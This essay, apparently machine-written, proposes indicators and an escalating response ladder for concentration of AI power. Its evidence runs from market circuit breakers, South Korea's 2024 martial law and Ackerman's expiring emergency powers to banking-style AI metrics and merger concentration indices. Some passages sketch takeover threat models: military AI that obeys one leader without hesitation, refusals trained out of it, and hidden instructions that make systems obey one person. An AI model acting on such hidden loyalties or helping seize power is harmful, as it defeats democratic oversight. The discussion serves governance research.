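When a halt begins, the price has to fall to 90, the pessimists' value. If each group owned half the wealth, the price would start at 95 and fall by only 5, so the drop is largest when few investors are pessimistic. Optimists who see a halt coming sell early to avoid the drop, which pushes the price down and makes the halt more likely, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

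In the published version of the study, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) test the model on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and investors traded more. The rise in volatility was steepest close to the threshold. These results fit the model but do not prove it, because the bad news that brings a market close to a threshold also makes prices volatile.

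However, research by WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the halts of March 2020. That month was a poor test because three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left investors little time to react to an approaching halt in the main market. Only the halt on 18 March followed a longer slide towards the threshold, of about two hours.

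In Chen and his co-authors' model, a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It makes very large falls within a day less likely but moderate falls more common. They also warn regulators not to set a threshold using only data from before the rule existed. If prices used to fall 5% on four days a year, adding a 5% threshold might make such falls more frequent.

The same could happen under the imaginary 70% law. If the combined share reached 68%, each of the five largest owners would want to order as many chips as possible, because any that waited might not get a licence. Their orders would push the share past the limit. Someone planning to seize power might also act sooner if an automatic response was about to make that harder.

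### South Korea's night of martial law

A legislature can act within hours if the law already specifies an action it can take. At about 10:27 pm on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. At about 1 am, the 190 of 300 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end it. At about 4:30 am, Yoon announced that he would comply.

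The Assembly had decided in just over two and a half hours, and Yoon then took almost three and a half to obey. In this system, human judgment triggers a mandatory response. South Korea's constitution does not need an indicator of when martial law has become dangerous, because members can look at what is happening and vote. It also specifies who decides, while the US Constitution does not specify who decides whether someone is an insurrectionist.

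But the vote came close to failing. It needed 151 members, so keeping 40 of the 190 out of the chamber would have defeated it. Police blocked the gates, and some members climbed over the fence. Soldiers landed by helicopter and broke windows to get in, while staff piled furniture in the corridors to hold them back. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the members out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

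AI could remove that last protection. Machines that obeyed the president without hesitation could seal the building minutes after the broadcast, before most members had arrived, so a response that took two and a half hours would come too late. Developers could instead train military AI to refuse orders to obstruct a legislature, which would make restraint more dependable than it is with soldiers. But whoever controlled the training could remove the refusal, perhaps without anyone noticing.

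### Emergency powers that lapse unless renewed

If soldiers had kept enough members out, South Korea's martial law would have continued, because ending it required a vote. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposed the opposite arrangement for emergencies after terrorist attacks. Ackerman, a legal scholar at Yale, would let the government act alone for at most one week if the legislature is sitting, or two if it is not. After that, emergency powers end unless legislators vote to keep them, and each renewal needs more votes:

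| Period | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|
| Next two or three months | Majority |
| Two months after that | 60% |
| Two months after that | 70% |
| Every later two months | 80% |

About seven months after the attack, any 21 members of a 100-member chamber could end the emergency. Ackerman thinks this would also restrain the government from the start, since a president who abused the powers would soon lose the votes to keep them. Legislators who doubted the need for an emergency could support it at first, when opposing it would be hardest, and withdraw their support later.

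Ackerman uses a scorecard by the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, to show that enough legislators might block a measure that needs an 80% vote. In the Congress that sat during the attacks of September 2001, 115 House members voted the group's way on at least 80% of the issues it scored. That is 26% of the House, more than the fifth needed to block such a measure.

A simple majority gives much weaker protection. Israel's parliament can renew a state of emergency by majority vote, and when Ackerman wrote, the country had been in one since its founding. US law makes an emergency even easier to continue. Under the National Emergencies Act, the president can renew one every year by giving notice, and Congress can end it only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Presidents have renewed an emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

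Under Ackerman's rule, emergency powers end if the legislature does nothing, so inaction favours dispersed power even when legislators are divided, afraid or locked out of their building. The same rule could apply to a government that took control of a company's AI systems in a crisis. It would have to return them on a fixed date unless legislators voted to extend its control, by a larger majority each time.

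Ackerman designed the proposal for attacks that frighten a country without threatening the state's survival. A leader who was seizing power might ignore the deadline. It would still matter while the leader needed soldiers and officials, who would know that orders given after it were unlawful. It would matter less once AI systems had replaced them. Engineers could make the systems stop working when their legal authority ran out, but a leader with full control of the software could remove that limit.

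*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule, 2011) criticises Ackerman's plan, which could be self-defeating in the way the title suggests. If politicians panic after an attack, as Ackerman expects, they may also repeal the rule meant to restrain them. Ackerman thinks an amendment to the US Constitution is unrealistic and suggests an ordinary law, which Congress could repeal by a simple majority. A country that put the rule in its constitution would have better protection.

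### Temporary holds and final sanctions

An automatic response is much easier to defend when it is a temporary hold than when it is a final sanction, such as breaking up a company or removing an official. A hold gives people time to check the indicator's reading, hear the affected party and decide what to do next.

The formula for weighing false alarms against missed dangers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that an unnecessary 30-day freeze on a company's new AI systems does 2 units of harm, and that a real danger would do 90. The freeze does not remove the danger by itself, but suppose it gives officials an even chance of doing so, which prevents 45 units of harm on average. The freeze is worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds

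2 / (2 + 45) ≈ 4%

The forced sale in the earlier example required about a 31% chance that the alarm was right, so an alarm that is right 17% of the time would justify the freeze but not the sale. An automatic hold also needs a body that is ready to act while it lasts. If officials did nothing during the 30 days, the freeze would prevent no harm and would not be justified, however likely the alarm was to be right.

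A hold must also last long enough for that body to decide. Fifteen minutes may be enough for investors to read the news, but investigators could not find a secret loyalty in an AI system in that time. But a longer hold does more harm if the alarm is false.

Even a short hold can be exploited. A competitor might push an indicator over its threshold to freeze a rival just before an important release. A company with a large lead might welcome a freeze on the whole industry because it would stop others from catching up. If a hold disabled AI systems that a country used for defence, an enemy could trigger the hold and then attack.

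Martial law is also supposed to be temporary, and Yoon's decree suspended the legislature that had the power to stop him. A law on AI emergencies should therefore limit any hold to the systems or purchases that triggered it, and leave legislatures and courts free to work. It should also bar anyone who gains from a hold from declaring or extending it.

The Roman Republic had a rule of this kind. In a crisis, either of the two consuls, its chief executives, could appoint a dictator for up to six months. He could not appoint himself, and nobody could extend the term. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three centuries, none of whom broke the limit. In 82 BC, after winning a civil war and capturing Rome, the general Sulla became dictator with no time limit.

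## A response ladder for indicators of AI power concentration

No published proposal appears to set a threshold at which concentrated AI power should prompt a response. Stead and Hobbs define the extreme form of the danger but do not suggest how much concentration is too much. *The AI Power Disparity Index* concentrates on the first of a handbook's ten steps for building an index, the theoretical framework, and recommends that experts from companies, universities and civil society settle the details through repeated surveys and interviews. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a plan for rebalancing power among governments, companies, the public and AI systems, relies on oversight bodies that can demand documents and on time limits for AI systems' authority to make decisions.

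Thresholds are unsettled even for AI safety, which has had far more attention than AI power concentration. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. A response ladder for power concentration therefore has to borrow from neighbouring fields, and the most detailed model so far comes from banking.

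### Banking rules adapted to AI safety

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis to the AI models that companies use internally. These are often more capable than the models on sale and face less regulation. A government office would collect reports of dangerous findings and pass them to groups of experts with response plans ready. Companies would also have to maintain safety buffers, such as independent tests and limits on a model's network access. Three metrics would determine how strict the buffers were, much as risk-weighted assets determine how much capital a bank needs.

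Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the score of the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry.

Cumulative red-team hours count the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave:

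CRTH = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ

For each evaluator i, h is the number of hours, ι is independence from the company, and α is access to the model. An alignment robustness score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

Mehta's example is a research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach 0.15, so its compute-at-risk is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the agent's autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, so a company that withholds information faces tighter rules. In this case they raise the compute-at-risk to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the strictest tier, beginning at 5 × 10²⁵.

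Testers have spent 1,680 hours on this agent. The company's own staff account for 1,200 of those hours, which an independence weight of 0.3 reduces to 360. Outside testers' hours also count for less because those testers had limited access. The weighted total is 588, below the illustrative minimum of 1,000. The agent also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. The company would have to cut the agent's link to its production software, stop giving it new users or tools, and submit it to independent tests.

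Companies could avoid a fixed threshold by timing their releases, so Mehta bases ordinary requirements on trailing metrics, which cover a recent period of weeks to a few quarters. Controls would tighten as soon as a test revealed a dangerous capability, even if those metrics had not yet changed.

Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index as the industry-wide counterpart of the credit-to-GDP gap. It tracks capability test results and how fast total compute-at-risk is growing at the most important companies. If the total rose from 1.0 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ in six months, the government office would have to address the 50% increase publicly, but it would keep the final say over requirements. This form of guided discretion may change little, judging by Europe, where authorities' buffer rates bore almost no relation to the credit gap.

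Another weakness of the index is that Mehta measures autonomy relative to the industry's most autonomous model. If every company's systems became twice as autonomous, A would stay the same for all of them, and compute-at-risk would reflect only the growth in computing power and any change in relative reach. Mehta considers a moving scale appropriate for monitoring an industry, and the capability tests might detect the increase in autonomy that the formula misses.

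Mehta also lists ways AI differs from banking. An auditor can check a bank's capital against its balance sheet, but there is no equivalent record for AI capability. Investors constantly reprice a bank's risk, and nothing similar happens for a dangerous AI system. Credit cycles last years, while AI can advance within weeks, so supervisors have less time to judge. And if the buffers fail, AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can rescue everyone afterwards.

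Ratios and tiers might create false assurance because of these gaps. Mehta replies that a pilot with simulated emergencies would test the metrics before anyone relied on them. The pilot would be voluntary, because neither of the two US agencies Mehta suggests has the legal power to demand such reports.

### What would have to change to measure power

Mehta's metrics concern models that misbehave, but a model that does exactly what its owner wants can also concentrate power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore examines the arrangement between people and AI, including when the technology works as its operators intend. A military system that always obeyed one general might score well for robustness, and thousands of hours of testing would make it look even safer.

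A version for power would have to assess people and organisations instead of single models. Regulators could add up the compute-at-risk of every model that one company or office controls. The reach factor would remain useful, especially if it gave more weight to hospitals, courts and armies than to other users. Regulators would need to replace red-team hours and robustness with measures of control, such as how many people must approve an order before a system carries it out, whether outsiders can inspect its records, and how quickly customers could switch to another supplier.

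Mehta's proposal would impose stricter requirements on "systemically important" AI companies, and it already counts concentration of computing power as one ground for choosing them. The focus on internal use is also worth keeping, because someone planning to seize power has good reason to keep the best systems private.

The central government office is harder to keep. Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities, demand backdoors or punish companies that fall out of favour. The proposed safeguards include a legal limit on how officials use the data, court review, and automatic expiry unless the legislature renews the system. Mehta still counts this danger among the main limitations of any design with a central coordinator.

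### Thresholds for incidents and for lost jobs

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria for when a report should reach higher authorities to ten AI incidents. Five incidents called for an international response, two for an alert and three for no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harms that build up from many small events or continue without a clear beginning.

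AI power concentration can grow in the same gradual way. For such conditions, Gomez and colleagues recommend a trigger based on an abnormal change, such as a bank's fraud losses exceeding their usual range. The share of AI computing power held by its five largest owners has grown by about four percentage points a year, so a rise of eight points in one year might count as abnormal. But this trigger would miss steady growth. At four points a year, the share would go from 71% to 91% in five years without setting it off, so a ladder needs thresholds for the level as well as the change.

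Gomez and colleagues also want some events to trigger a response before anyone is harmed, as a single case of smallpox does under international health rules. They reserve this for cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. The discovery that police AI systems secretly obey one person would qualify. California's law on advanced AI, by contrast, counts the theft of a model as a critical incident only once there has been physical injury or property damage, and a takeover could succeed without causing either.

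The framework excluded one of the ten incidents, which involved military targeting, because existing regulations exclude military uses. A response ladder for AI power concentration with the same exclusion would miss some of the most dangerous cases. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger works only if whoever must decide has the data. Some state-run influence campaigns left no sign in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and journalists found them.

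OpenAI has proposed an automatic trigger tied to disruption from AI, which may accompany concentration of power. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, includes an "adaptive" safety net. Governments would first make sure that existing programmes such as unemployment insurance could cope with many more claims. Cash payments, training and wage insurance would then expand automatically when disruption passed defined thresholds. OpenAI has not said what the thresholds should be. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and reports more than 400 responses by June.

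The proposal has critics. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to tying benefits to job losses in particular industries, because similar conditions excluded many workers from an earlier American programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that OpenAI lobbied against a California bill with audits and incident reports much like those it now recommends, though it may have objected to regulation by a single state. According to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), the ideas would become politically viable only if disruption was severe enough to scramble US political coalitions. If legislators adopt a trigger only at that point, it cannot reassure anyone beforehand.

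Once in place, such benefits would probably be more credible than limits on powerful companies, because millions of recipients would defend them. But monthly payments would replace workers' income without replacing the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Stead and Hobbs explain that people have kept a stake in their societies partly because employers and armies needed them.

### An illustrative ladder

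The ladder below illustrates how these parts could fit together, but nobody has tested it. It applies to a company and uses the concentration index from merger law, calculated from shares of AI computing power. An independent body publishes the index with a range that reflects uncertainty in the data. The thresholds of 1,800 and 2,500 come from US merger guidelines, where they concern competition, and no one has shown that they mark a danger to democracy.

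| Response | Evidence required | What follows | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | None | The body publishes the index, its range and the largest shares every quarter | Nobody |
| Duty to explain | Best estimate above 1,800 | The responsible minister has 60 days to act or give the legislature public reasons for not acting | Nobody, though giving reasons satisfies the duty |
| Independent audit | Top of the range above 2,500 | Auditors have 90 days to find out who really controls the computing power | The legislature, by two-thirds |
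| Presumption against acquisitions and exclusive state contracts | Bottom of the range above 2,500 after an audit, and one company above 30% | That company may not buy rivals or sign such contracts unless it proves that they pose no danger | A court that accepts the company's proof, or the legislature by 60% |
| Temporary hold with expedited review | Evidence of an event listed in the law, whatever the index | A court filing by the auditors freezes the step in question for 30 days, with a hearing within seven | The court at any time; an extension needs 60% of the legislature, and a second one 70% |

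The majority required for each step depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An unnecessary audit does little harm, so the law can make audits hard to cancel. In a legislature of 100 members, a government with 55 seats would need 12 more votes to reach the two-thirds required. The presumption could do more harm if circumstances changed, so lifting it takes only 60%, though still more than a simple majority. Congress has used ordinary laws to cancel or postpone the cuts required by its 2010 pay-as-you-go law every time. A hold expires automatically, and each extension requires a larger majority, as in Ackerman's plan for emergency powers.

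Like Ackerman's rule, these vote requirements would be safer in a constitution than in an ordinary law, which a simple majority can repeal. But few countries will amend their constitutions for an untested index, so at first the requirements would hold largely because breaking them would be embarrassing.

The presumption covers only a company with more than 30% because a rule based on the index alone could protect the leader. Suppose five companies have shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10%. If the two smallest merge, the index rises by 200, but the leader gains a stronger rival. If the leader instead buys one of the two smallest, the index rises by 800, and only this purchase should face the presumption.

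### How much error each response can bear

The index for those five companies is 2,650, which appears to be safely above 2,500. But suppose the body can establish only that the leader's share lies between 32% and 48%. The other four have squared shares of 1,050 when they hold 60% of the total, and if their shares keep the same proportions, the index is

s² + 1,050 × ((100 − s) / 60)²

where s is the leader's share in per cent.

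| Leader's true share | Index |
|---|---|
| 32% | about 2,370 |
| 36.3% | 2,500 |
| 40% | 2,650 |
| 48% | about 3,090 |

The index is above 2,500 only if the leader's share is above 36.3%. If every share between 32% and 48% is equally likely, the chance of this is (48 − 36.3) / 16, or about 73%, which is too low to say with confidence that the market has crossed the threshold.

Publication needs no threshold, so the body can publish the indicator however large the error, as long as it also publishes the range. The duty to explain applies because the whole range is above 1,800. The audit goes ahead because the top of the range is above 2,500. Using the top of the range, like Mehta's use of upper values, discourages companies from hiding information. The presumption does not apply, because the bottom of the range is below the line.

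The audit and the presumption use opposite ends of the range because they differ in what a mistake costs. In the earlier example of false alarms, 17% of situations above the threshold were dangerous, and about 1% of those below it. With a 73% chance of being above the threshold, the probability of danger is

0.73 × 17% + 0.27 × 1% ≈ 13%

Suppose that an unnecessary audit does 1 unit of harm, and that an audit of a real danger prevents 45 units on average. The audit is then worthwhile if the probability of real danger is above 1 / (1 + 45), or about 2%. Suppose also that the presumption would do 15 units of harm if unnecessary and prevent 90 if the danger was real. It then requires a probability of 15 / (15 + 90), or about 14%. A certain crossing, where the probability of danger is 17%, would justify the presumption, but an uncertain one, where it is 13%, falls just short. The uncertain crossing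 might be enough under different estimates of harm, so legislators should state how many false alarms and misses they accept. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends this for monitoring AI systems, along with regular recalibration of thresholds.

The audit can also settle whether the presumption applies. If it shows that the leader's share is between 37% and 43%, the index is between about 2,530 and 2,800, so the presumption applies. If the share is between 34% and 38%, the index could still be as low as 2,430, so the presumption does not apply.

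Incomplete data cause another error by making the index too low. *Artificial Intelligence*, the study of supply-chain chokepoints, squares only the shares of suppliers that its sources name, which keeps its index values conservative. If the body could not identify the two smallest owners in the example, the same method would give 2,450 instead of 2,650. A conservative value suits the presumption, but a body deciding whether to order an audit should allow for the missing owners.

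The hold avoids these problems because it is triggered by a listed event rather than the index. The index might stay above 2,500 for years, so a hold based on it would either expire without changing anything or be renewed every month until it amounted to a permanent ban. A listed event gives the court something specific to freeze and a question it can answer. The list might include hidden instructions that make a system obey one person, or an unapproved transfer of control over AI used by the police. The evidence can still be wrong, so the company gets a hearing within a week.

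### When the government is gaining the power

A government could replace most of its soldiers and officials with AI without changing the index. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that companies concentrate power through data and computing resources, while states do so through surveillance and automated administration. Stead and Hobbs call the result unitary leadership, because the head of state no longer depends on generals and senior officials.

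An indicator for governments would therefore have to measure how much one person can order without anyone else's agreement. For example, if AI systems performed 30% of a police force's work and one office could direct two-thirds of that work alone, that office would control 20% of the force's work. Nobody publishes such a figure, and no research shows whether 20% is dangerous. Until research does, legislators could require a second approval for every such system instead of waiting for a share to cross a threshold.

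The responses would have to change as well. A minister required to explain the government's own conduct can issue a statement that commits it to nothing. An audit that the government orders or can cancel is little better. In this case, a third of the legislature should be able to start the audit, so that the opposition can act, and no vote should be able to stop it. The auditors would need access to secret systems and would report to a committee on which the government has no majority.

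The presumption would become a rule about contracts. If a government wanted to buy all its army's AI from one developer, or let one office control that AI, the contract would have no effect until a court approved it. Rival developers, regional governments and employees should be able to challenge the contract in court, as outsiders can under US merger law, because both parties to the contract gain from it.

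A hold is the hardest response to apply to a government, since the people who would enforce it work for the government. Funding that expires unless legislators renew it would help. The law could also require developers to stop supplying a system when the government's legal authority to use it ends. But a developer that can switch off a country's army has dangerous power too, and might use it in a dispute over prices. Splitting the work among several developers would reduce both dangers.

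None of this would restrain a government that already controls two-thirds of the legislature and appoints the judges, though the ladder could make that government's actions harder to conceal. The more promising time to act is before automation, while carrying out an unlawful order still requires people.

Governments may be poorly prepared for a crisis of AI power concentration. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, compared the capabilities states would need in four types of AI emergency. They judged existing institutions less able to improvise a response to power concentration or loss of control than to biological or cyber threats. The evidence is preliminary, since they assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each. They also warn that disagreement about whether a threshold has been crossed can block action,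 and that states need to know well in advance who will act and with what authority.

### The case for publishing the figures and doing nothing more

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why existing ways of correcting it would fail. For example, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Stead and Hobbs. That share alone adds 8,100 points to the index, which makes TSMC one of the most alarming companies in the AI industry by that measure, even though it makes chips to other companies' designs and has no police force.

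Nobody can check an indicator of AI power against past takeovers, because there have been none. Economists could test the credit gap against dozens of banking crises, yet most of its alarms in US data were false. Measured concentration also depends on what is counted. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* gives figures that convert, on the scale used in merger law, to 540 for relationships among computing and hardware companies and 360 for those among companies that work on models. For ownership of computing power, where five companies hold 71%, the score is at least about 1,000, which assumes the five have equal shares. The true score could be above or below 1,800, depending on how they divide the 71%.

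Companies would also try to change the figure. If the leader in the earlier example sold data centres worth 10 percentage points to a friendly investor and rented them back, the index would fall from 2,650 to 2,050 even though the leader still controlled them. Large companies might even welcome the ladder, because they can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small rivals and could demand audits of those rivals. If the index only informed the public, companies would have less reason to manipulate it, and researchers could improve it without a legal fight over every revision.

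These objections are strong enough to rule out an automatic sale or freeze based on the index, but they are weaker against an explanation or an audit. An audit is the best way to discover a sale like the one to the friendly investor. Regulators could also copy a banking rule that Mehta describes, which stops banks from using their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. If the standard method gave a company 40% of computing power, its own method could not reduce that below 29%.

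Publication alone is also useful only if someone can still act on the information later. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI even if they came to believe that its risks were unacceptable. The restrictions it considers depend on monitored data centres and records of where new chips go. A government that waited for proof of danger before setting these up might be too late. Information is also of little use when the official who receives it is the one gaining power.

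The evidence supports starting with publication, the duty to explain and the audit, and using holds only for listed events. The presumption should wait until several years of audits show how large the errors are and whether the index rises for harmful or harmless reasons. Legislators could write the presumption into law now with a start date five years away, and require a 60% vote to postpone it. Companies would then know about it before they made their largest investments, and researchers would have time to replace the index if the audits showed it measured the wrong thing.
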